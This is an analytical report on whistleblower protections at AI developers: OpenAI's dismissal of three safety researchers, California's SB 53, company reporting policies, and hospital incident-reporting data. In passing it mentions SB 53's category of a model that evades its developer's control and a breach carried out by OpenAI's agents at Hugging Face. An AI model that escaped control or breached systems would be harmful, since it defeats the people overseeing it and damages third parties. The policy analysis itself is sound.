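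OpenAI addressed the three dismissals together. It told NPR that each researcher had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. In public it referred to a "thorough investigation", as CBS News reported, and to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

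Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin reported that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

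The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Someone leaking designs would have reason to use them, but so would someone worried about hackers or, like Sutskever in 2023, about leaks. The deleted messages can't clear the researchers, because they can't show what the researchers told Greenblatt. Redwood was one of the two organisations OpenAI had invited in, so it is harder to tell authorised work from a leak without knowing what the researchers and Greenblatt discussed.

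OpenAI had reasons to worry about leaks. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a secret technique behind Astra. The three denied being its source for concerns about monitoring the model. The dismissals also followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. The company also had reasons to want fewer critics in contact with outsiders, because METR's inquiry and the warnings about Astra had embarrassed it. OpenAI could have had both motives, and the public evidence does not show which was decisive.

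### Pretext as a problem of proof

A dismissal can be retaliation even if the employee broke a rule. Most large employers have information rules broad enough that busy people can break them by accident. An employer that usually overlooks such breaches can enforce the rules against people it wants to remove and cite a real breach for each dismissal.

As an invented example, suppose 400 employees of a company break an information rule in one year, and 20 of them have also raised safety concerns. The company dismisses four of the 20 and four of the other 380. All eight broke the rule, but the employees who had raised concerns were 19 times as likely to be dismissed as the others (20% against about 1.05%). None of the eight could discover this from their own file, because they would need the company's records on employees who broke the rule and kept their jobs.

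Even those records could be misleading. Staff who work with outside evaluators handle sensitive material in front of outsiders, so they have more chances to commit a serious breach than colleagues who work only internally. A fair comparison needs people with similar duties who committed similar breaches, and a safety team may have only a handful of them. OpenAI could help its case by showing that it had dismissed other employees for the same conduct when they had no history of criticising the company.

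Written reasons would make it easier to test whether the stated grounds for a dismissal are a pretext. If an employer must state at the time which rule an employee broke, when and how, it cannot easily substitute a better reason later, and the employee can respond to a specific accusation. OpenAI's public explanation stayed broadly the same between 1 and 9 October, which counts slightly in its favour, but it was too general for anyone to check. The company may have had good reason not to publish details, since describing leaked designs could leak them again, but it could still have given each researcher a private written explanation. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

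The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. If employees must prove that retaliation caused their dismissal, they will often lose, because the employer holds the emails, the investigation file and the records of comparable cases. If the employer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, it has to produce that evidence. But this second rule also gives employees who expect to be dismissed more reason to game the protection. California law has its own rules on who must prove what.

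Whistleblower law may not cover this case. Charlie Bullock of the group LawAI wrote soon after the dismissals that existing law protects California whistleblowers who tell the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. He thought it probably should not cover disclosures to outside safety organisations. Nolan quoted him as having no firm opinion on whether the dismissals were right, because he did not know what the three had shared. This rule is hard to apply to an evaluator that the company has invited in, because its staff are outsiders but Korbak was supposed to talk to them. An employee in his position may have to guess which answers count as cooperation and which as an unprotected leak.

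If the managers whose decisions an employee criticised also run the investigation and choose the penalty, even an honest finding will convince few people. A recusal rule would exclude those managers, including, in a case like Wang's, the executive whose email she opened. An independent director or outside arbitrator could review confidential material without publishing it and compare the penalty with those in similar cases. Korbak said that the head of safety told him he was dismissed, and staff might hesitate to take their next concern to the same person.

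### How a dismissal can silence colleagues

Colleagues usually know that someone has left but don't see the evidence behind the dismissal. They have to guess whether the person leaked secrets or annoyed an executive, so even a justified dismissal can raise r, their estimate of the chance that reporting will bring punishment. A vague explanation makes this worse, because anyone who has ever mishandled a document can imagine the company using the mistake against them.

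A small rise in r can be enough to stop someone from reporting. In the earlier example, the engineer with unvested shares decided to report a middle manager because her expected gain of $200,000 was slightly more than her expected cost of $190,000. If the dismissal of three colleagues raises her estimate of r from 10% to 15%, her expected cost rises to $280,000 and she stays silent. Her estimate might rise this way whether or not the three had leaked anything.

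The evidence that the dismissals made other OpenAI staff less willing to speak comes mainly from the dismissed researchers. They wrote that communications about their case had left current employees "afraid to speak". Wang said the company was spreading vague rumours internally to discredit them, and that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next. Former colleagues may well have told the three in private that they were afraid, but the three also had an interest in portraying the harm as widespread. A survey of staff or a count of how often they contacted evaluators before and after October would be stronger evidence, though frightened staff might not answer a company survey candidly.

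OpenAI tried to reassure its employees. In an internal memo on 7 October, the day before the researchers published their letter, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Its public statement praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas." Such assurances are easy to give, and they leave staff unsure which conversations with outsiders are safe. OpenAI could make this clear by publishing examples of permitted and forbidden contact, without revealing anything about the three.

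Employees also interpret a dismissal in light of earlier ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the personnel department formally warned him for sharing a memo with the board about protecting the company's secrets from espionage. The warning is especially relevant to concerns about a chief executive because the board can overrule one. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company asked Aschenbrenner about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him. OpenAI later dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

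These disputes can discourage reporting, but they do not prove a pattern of dismissing safety staff on pretexts. A company with many outspoken safety staff will sometimes dismiss one for ordinary misconduct, and the cases that reach the press are the contested ones.

### A resignation at Anthropic

According to NPR, the Hugging Face breach also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned publicly in September 2026 about where AI was heading and drew lawmakers' attention. It is unclear whether the researcher tried Anthropic's internal channels first. Those channels could have changed Anthropic's own conduct, but they had no authority over OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the breach, or over the industry as a whole. By resigning, the researcher avoided the risk of being dismissed for speaking out, but gave up the job and any further influence from inside the company.

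## California's law and the companies' own policies: where a complaint about a chief executive goes

In 2023 Sutskever had to work out for himself how to take a complaint about Altman to OpenAI's directors. Staff at AI developers now have more written rules, including a California law and the reporting policies that some companies have published. To see how these rules treat a complaint about a chief executive, suppose the engineer in the earlier example tests a new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The chief executive orders staff to withhold the result from the board, the company releases the model, and the engineer wants to report him.

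### Who can report under California's law, and what

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and added a section to California's Labor Code to protect staff who report problems. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces that section.

The new protections are mainly for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include injuries resulting from a loss of control over a model, and injury or damage resulting from the theft of a model. It is unclear how many people the definition includes. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it might extend to anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only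 to safety team members who work on catastrophic risks.

The engineer is probably covered on either reading, but she may know only the test result. The assistant who put together the board papers knows that the result was missing from them, but is probably not covered. Contractors aren't covered either, although developers often hire them to test models. A contractor who worked full-time for a single company would have to persuade a court that they were really an employee.

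Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

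- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's result fits the definition because it involves a biological weapon, but many other worrying results would not. The definition excludes the risk of a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large the damage. It also excludes the risk from a model that endangers hundreds of people in separate incidents. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the threshold will discourage reports, because staff can seldom calculate how many people a new kind of risk might kill. However, they need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

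Covered employees can also report a breach of SB 53, which bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and requires them to follow their own published frameworks. Withholding a test result from directors is not in itself a breach, but the engineer could report one if the company told the public that the model had passed its tests, or if its framework promised the board such results. The assistant could too, because section 1102.5, an older part of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. The assistant may therefore be safer complaining that the company misled the public than that the chief executive misled the board.

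Protection also depends on who receives the report. Section 1107.1 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee making the report, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The chief executive fits this list more clearly than an independent director does. A director is not normally an employee, so a report to one would be protected only if a court accepted that the director has authority over the person reporting. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list.

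### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

The quarterly rule could help the engineer the most, because it gives directors a way to hear about a problem that management would rather keep from them. But if she files her complaint the day after a quarterly report, the directors may not see it for three months, and many people could have used the model by then.

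When a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share the report does not apply "with respect to that officer or director". The company must still show the engineer's complaint to the other officers and directors, but it need not show it to the chief executive.

The exception is much weaker than a full recusal rule. Under it, the company doesn't have to show the chief executive the complaint, but it still may. The exception also applies only to the quarterly sharing, so people who work for the chief executive may read the complaint first, decide who investigates it and write the response that the board sees. SB 53 requires a reasonable process but has no rule on who investigates an accused officer or who decides the outcome. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could put the channel under its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under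 an executive who might one day be the subject of a report.

The exception also requires the reporter to make an allegation against the officer. Suppose only a few people heard the chief executive order the result removed from the board papers, and the engineer is afraid that he will recognise her, so she writes only that "someone" removed it. The company would then have to send her complaint to him and the other officers. To keep it from him, she has to say that he gave the order, which is the detail most likely to identify her.

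Nothing in SB 53 explicitly stops a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. If the company opens its channel only to covered employees, fewer people could have written the report, which makes the author easier to identify. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. If she reports a sincere suspicion without reasonable cause and then loses her anonymity, she may have no claim under that section.

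### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons independent of the report.

This second standard is harder to meet than the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that something be more likely than not. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway, the company would win under the ordinary standard but should lose under SB 53, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing.

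The first step may be harder for someone who reported anonymously, because she would probably have to show that whoever punished her knew or suspected that she wrote the report. A channel that hides her identity well can therefore make retaliation harder to prove if someone guesses correctly.

A judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred can also issue a temporary order against the company before the case ends. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover her lawyers' fees.

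The official penalty is small. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of SB 53's other rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. Lawsuit damages are more likely to deter the company, but the employee has to bring the suit herself, possibly after losing her job.

These rules mainly reduce r, the chance of punishment, and L, the resulting loss. They do less to raise q, the chance that a report changes anything. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

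### Which developers the law applies to

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must provide the anonymous channel and the quarterly reports.

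The Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. A single training run or a good year of sales can change the list, so it may be out of date. A company can also build a leading model without crossing the computing threshold, because better methods can partly substitute for more computation. An engineer may therefore work for one of the best-known AI companies and still have no legal right to an anonymous reporting channel.

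### Other states, the EU and Washington

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has the same basic structure as SB 53 after recent amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Staff in New York can also use the state's general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI considers broader than California's. It covers contractors and reports of significant danger to even one person, so the engineer would not have to estimate whether the model might harm more than 50 people.

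Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law requires the same anonymous channel and monthly updates as California's, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade nine AI developers. Its penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If that includes its rules on retaliation, an employee would depend on the attorney general to take up her case.

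The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) for European staff lists former employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and board members among those the directive may protect. It also says EU law may protect people who go to the press, for example if they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone may conceal the evidence. If a chief executive has already hidden a result from the board, staff have some reason to believe that evidence may be concealed. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act.

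By late January 2026, Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report AI safety problems that existing US federal whistleblower laws do not mention. Existing protection can also depend on where someone reports, since the Supreme Court has ruled that one major financial law does not protect people who report only inside their company.

The White House accord of September 2026 may also help. If the outside auditor that OpenAI promised to work with could compare the original test records with the board papers, it might find the missing result even if nobody reported it. But an auditor that received only what the chief executive had approved would know no more than the board.

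### OpenAI: Compliance and the "appropriate manager"

OpenAI replaced a three-page reporting policy with a thirteen-page one on 12 January 2026. If the engineer worked there, she could report her concern to her manager, human resources or the legal department. She could also go to Compliance, the team that oversees reports, or write anonymously through the Integrity Line, an online system that Compliance manages. OpenAI promises not to trace anonymous users and says it has no access to the metadata that would identify them. It can still send them questions through the system.

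The next step depends on how Compliance classifies her complaint. OpenAI defines misconduct to include violations of law and intentional violations of its AI safety policies. It has a separate category, "AI Safety Concerns", for worries that a model could cause harm or that the company has not followed its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A complaint that the chief executive hid a dangerous test result could fit both categories.

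If Compliance treats the complaint as misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigation team, and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and discusses the findings with departments such as personnel, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action".

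For an ordinary employee, the appropriate manager is easy to identify. A chief executive has no manager except the board, so the board or one of its committees would presumably decide, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly. The gap matters most if Compliance investigates the vice-president who removed the result from the board papers, rather than the chief executive who ordered the removal. The vice-president's manager may be the chief executive, who would then help decide the outcome of a case about his own instruction.

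If Compliance treats the complaint as an AI safety concern, it works with subject experts to check whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, rather than opening a formal investigation. That question is close to what the engineer is alleging. Compliance can then decide that the appropriate people were already involved, or pass the concern "as appropriate" to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Senior leadership includes the chief executive, and this part of OpenAI's policy has no rule that keeps a complaint about him away from him.

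Compliance therefore has a great deal of discretion over a complaint about someone who may control its budget. In the AI Safety Index's company survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said that the people who handle their reports can investigate senior management without management's approval and can hire outside experts. This gives some reassurance about the start of an inquiry, but leaves open who acts on the findings.

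Two outside assessments disagree about how OpenAI handles reports about executives. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports AI company staff, discussed OpenAI's previous policy with the company's leaders. AIWI concluded in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It praised Compliance's larger role, the deadlines and the separate category for AI safety. But it found no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors.

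AIWI's reading is closer to the policy's text. OpenAI mentions two board committees in its policy, but Compliance decides whether to involve them, and the policy includes no instructions for contacting either one directly. OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down, but that would be of limited use to an engineer deciding whether to report the chief executive, because she can rely only on what she knows about.

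### Anthropic: who hears about the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's published reporting rules are narrower. They apply to breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it has a broader internal whistleblowing policy, but it has not published that one.

Anthropic has changed who receives these reports. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the version published in December 2025. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the scaling policy, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about that officer went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, another co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A complaint about the officer would therefore reach someone who had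 authority over him but belonged to the same small group of founders.

Anthropic widened the choice of recipients in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, "at least one recipient will be a member of the Board". Anthropic (2026) published a matching update to its reporting policy on 24 March, which also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July, kept the commitment to include a board member.

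The promise doesn't require the director to be independent, so a founder on the board would satisfy it. Daniela Amodei was already a director when she was the designated recipient in December, so Anthropic could have kept its promise in February without changing who received the reports. The wording "at least one recipient" also allows the officer to receive a report about himself, as long as a director receives it too. Anthropic could easily close both gaps by requiring an independent director and excluding anyone named in the report. It has candidates for this role because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of its directors.

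This rule applies only to complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the engineer's complaint is about the chief executive, she would have to choose among executives who work, directly or indirectly, for the person she is accusing. She could get around this by naming the officer as well. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer jointly approve the company's Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. If a test result was missing from a Risk Report, the engineer could fairly say that her complaint concerned both of them. But she should not have to accuse a second person to get her complaint to a director.

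The approval process also affects what the board knows. Staff draft a Risk Report and gather comments from colleagues, and then the chief executive and the officer decide whether the report is adequate. They send the report and the comments to the board and the trust only after making that decision. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors are already creating. In other cases, directors mostly learn about the risks from the two people who have already approved the report.

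Anthropic has some protection against results being left out of its Risk Report, because it promises to give the full version to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that a test they had worked on was missing. This also makes an anonymous reporter harder to identify, since any of those readers could have spotted the omission. Until July, Anthropic had promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some information had become too sensitive, but still gives the rest of those staff a lightly redacted version.

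Anthropic promises that if the engineer reported the omission, it would investigate promptly and protect her from retaliation. It would tell the board about her report in a quarterly update whether or not it found the complaint justified, and would notify the board promptly if the complaint proved true and involved a material safety risk. These commitments are useful because they limit an executive's power to keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. But Dario Amodei sits on the board, and Anthropic's scaling policy has no exception for withholding the quarterly updates from a director who is the subject of a report.

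A breach of the scaling policy is also not automatically a breach of California law. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. To be protected by law and not just by Anthropic's promise, the engineer would need to show that the omission also created a kind of danger or violation that California recognises.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

By the summer of 2026, only two of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy. At the other seven, outsiders can only partly tell where the engineer's complaint goes.

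Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own. Its parent company's code of conduct describes several ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and contractors. Google gave the Future of Life Institute more detail in a survey and received full marks for having a separate channel for reports about executives. Outsiders know about that channel only from Google's answers, so it is hard for them to check.

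Meta shares its whistleblower and complaint policy with staff but not with the public. It is also writing new rules for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and the reports will ultimately go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. These people may be able to understand a dangerous test result, but they are poorly placed to judge a complaint about Mark Zuckerberg, their chief executive, who controls most of the shareholder votes.

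xAI has said that its employees have "whistleblower protections" when they warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It has published no policy explaining how to report Elon Musk or anyone else within the company. In the engineer's case, the threat might well be imminent, but an earlier warning about a poor test or an incomplete board paper might not qualify.

The following table gives some of the Index's scores for these policies, out of 10.

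| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole policy | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate channel for reports about executives or directors | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures of whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

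The top three companies' averages are too close to support a ranking, and some of the individual scores are doubtful. For example, the Index gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI describes this feature of the Integrity Line in its policy. A company also scores 0 when the Future of Life Institute has no information, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than a missing safeguard. An employee who can read her company's internal policy may know that it is better than its score suggests.

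A company with a good policy can also treat its critics badly. The Index's reviewers thought Meta's written rules reasonable but criticised its treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who published a memoir about the company. Meta obtained an emergency ruling that forbade her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case was not about AI safety, but an engineer at Meta would probably consider it before reporting Zuckerberg.

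### How many people use these channels

AIWI warns staff to get legal advice before they use any company's internal channel. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. About 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases in 2021 had first reported internally, but 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented involved people who had done so.

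The two figures describe different groups, successful whistleblowers and victims of retaliation. If they described the same group, people who started internally would be about six times as likely as the others to appear in a retaliation case, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Some difference is likely, because an employer cannot easily punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report. That is an advantage of reporting to a regulator, especially when the person accused runs the company. However, a regulator may understand the test result less well than the engineer's colleagues do, or have no power to act on it.

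AI companies' own figures would be more useful, but the companies have published almost none. All nine developers in the Index scored 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its channel as part of a review with METR, according to AIWI. It has also committed to monitoring its system and having it reviewed, but not to publishing the results. Companies in other industries, including Siemens and Volkswagen, publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so confidentiality alone does not explain why AI companies publish so little.

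To show whether staff are willing to report their chief executive, a company would have to publish more than the total number of reports. It would have to publish how many reports concerned an officer or director, how many of those an independent director read, and what happened to the reporters over the following year. If a company announced that it had received one complaint about an executive this year after none the year before, the announcement might prompt a search for the person who made it. Combining several years of reports, or having an outside body combine the figures from several companies, would reduce this risk.

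## Hospital incident reporting: many reports, few about senior people

Outsiders know little about how well AI developers' reporting channels work, but auditors have measured what share of harmful events similar channels in hospitals capture. A patient's medical record often shows harm even if nobody reported it, so reviewers can count the harmful events in a sample of records and check how many appear in the reporting system.

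An incident report is a short account of an event that harmed a patient or could have, such as a fall, an infection or a wrong dose. It need not accuse anyone, but when a senior doctor's conduct causes the harm, a nurse who saw it has to decide whether to say so on a form that the doctor's colleagues may read.

### From form to feedback

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, reproduces one hospital's report about a patient who got up unassisted and fell in a bathroom. Someone logged the fall five minutes later. The form named the patient, the employee who reported the fall, the attending physician and three employees who reviewed the report. It had fields for the type of fall, the injury, its severity, and any equipment or medication involved. At the third of three levels of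 review, a reviewer had to record whether anyone had drafted a memo to the leaders of the medical staff.

The next step is triage, in which someone decides how urgent a report is and who should handle it. HHS OIG traced 40 reports through this process. Staff had filed 29 of them in general systems, which either alerted people such as department managers or stored the report for patient safety staff, who checked for new ones daily or at the end of each shift. The other 11 went into specialised systems, such as those for infections, and patient safety staff usually learned of these only from periodic summaries. When a nurse logged a pressure ulcer in one such system, patient safety staff did not see the report until the end of the month.

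Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events. Patient safety staff ran half of these investigations, while managers of the departments involved and clinical specialists ran the rest. Most were reviews of a single event, and they often covered whether the attending physicians had met the standard of care. Some hospitals used a root-cause analysis, a more thorough search for everything that contributed to an event. Managers who investigated events in their own departments might have to judge the effects of their own decisions.

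Finally, the hospital should tell staff what it has learned. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, requires participating hospitals to have ways to give feedback. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (2018), a commentary by researchers who study incident reports, warned that a lack of feedback had left some people who had filed reports frustrated and disillusioned. People who never hear what happened to their last report may see less point in filing another.

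### The legal shield

Staff may hesitate to write down a mistake if a patient's lawyer can later read the report in court. Congress addressed this in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses reports from several hospitals. The U.S. Code's *Title 42, § 299b–22* makes these reports privileged, so with few exceptions nobody can demand them for a lawsuit or use them as evidence. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or information that the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system.

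The privilege also applies in disciplinary hearings before state professional bodies. This may encourage a surgeon to admit an error, but it prevents the body from using a nurse's report about that surgeon as evidence. The body would have to rely on the medical record, witnesses and other material from outside the reporting system.

The Act also bars a hospital from dismissing someone, or denying them a promotion, for reporting in good faith to a patient safety organisation. The same applies to a report to the hospital itself, if the person intended it to be passed on to such an organisation. Someone who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and back pay. But a nurse who complains to her manager about a surgeon may not be protected, because she may never have meant her complaint to leave the hospital.

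The privilege can also make it harder for an employee to challenge a dismissal. In *Tinal v. Norton Healthcare* (2014), Norton had dismissed Maria Tinal, a hospital pharmacist who had returned to work after brain surgery. Norton said she had accumulated too many disciplinary points for medication errors. She alleged disability discrimination and wanted to show that colleagues had made comparable errors and kept their jobs. Norton withheld 84 documents, including 77 reports of medication events. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky ruled that the privilege applied, although it accepted that this put substantial obstacles in her way.

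Like the researchers OpenAI dismissed, Tinal had a problem of proof because the employer held the records of comparable cases. The Act makes an exception for people who sue over retaliation for reporting, but Tinal had not alleged this.

HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that the programme had fallen short of its national aims, partly because some hospitals were unsure of its legal protections and reluctant to share their data.

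The U.S. Senate's *Patient Safety and Whistleblower Protections Act*, a bill drafted in 2026, would protect more kinds of report, including a complaint to a supervisor. It would presume that any punishment within 180 days of a report was retaliation unless the hospital showed otherwise. Hospitals in Medicare would need an anonymous channel and a process for investigating reports made through it. However, the bill has no recusal rule, so a hospital's chief executive could still influence an inquiry into a report about their own conduct.

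### How much harm the systems capture

To measure the capture rate, HHS OIG took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened their records for signs of harm, and physicians then examined the 420 cases that needed a closer look and identified 302 harmful events. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system had recorded it.

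Hospitals gave information on 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or an estimated 14%. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The true rate may be a little higher, since two years had passed and some hospitals may have lost records or withheld them for fear of liability.

Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They reported only 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient, and did not report four deaths from excessive bleeding after blood-thinning medication. They reported 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. By contrast, they reported every fall in the sample. Falls are sudden and easy to recognise, and hospitals often train staff to report them.

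HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) identified the harmful events, again through screening by nurses and review by physicians. Its *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) traced what hospitals had done about them. The table compares the two studies, using figures for the later one from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

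| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harmful events found in their records | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals gave information | 293, from 189 hospitals | 266, from 154 hospitals |
| Systems that counted as capturing an event | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 253 (86%) | 49% |
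| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The two studies are weak evidence that hospital staff have become more willing to report. The capture rate seems to have more than doubled, and could be as high as 51% if hospitals captured all the unclear events, but the later study also counted events that hospitals found without a report from staff. Medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. If these groups did not overlap, staff reports alone could account for at most 6% of the captured events.

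Both studies defined harm broadly. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that the later one counted any undesirable outcome of care not caused by the patient's underlying disease, whether or not it was preventable. Only 43% of the patients' harmful events were preventable. Many events involved no mistake, so a low capture rate does not mean that staff concealed the events that went unreported.

### Why staff do not report

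In the 2012 study, hospital administrators gave their views on why staff had not reported each missed event. For 62% of all events, they thought staff had not seen the event as reportable, for example because there was no obvious error or the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25% were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not this time. For these, administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

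The later study found similar reasons. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Reporting was not standard practice for a further 16%, or 18% according to Fierce Healthcare. For 8%, staff said their systems should have captured the event.

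If these explanations are right, most unreported events fail at the first stage of whistleblowing, because staff don't recognise that there is something to report. Better protection from retaliation would do little to get an infection reported if the nurse thinks it is a normal complication. Clearer definitions would help more, and HHS OIG recommended a national classification of patient harm.

But both studies got their explanations from hospitals. An administrator may not know that a nurse kept quiet because she was afraid of a surgeon, and one who does know has some reason not to tell a federal auditor. The figures therefore show that confusion about definitions is common, but not that fear is rare. Fear probably matters more when a report would embarrass someone powerful than when it describes a patient slipping in a bathroom.

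### The hospital with more reports can be safer

Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur at Hospital A in a year and its staff report 14% of them, the rate HHS OIG found in 2012. At Hospital B, 600 occur and staff report 38%. HHS OIG calculated that hospitals would have reached 38% if staff had reported every event of the types they commonly reported.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 600 |
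| Capture rate | 14% | 38% |
| Reports | 140 | 228 |
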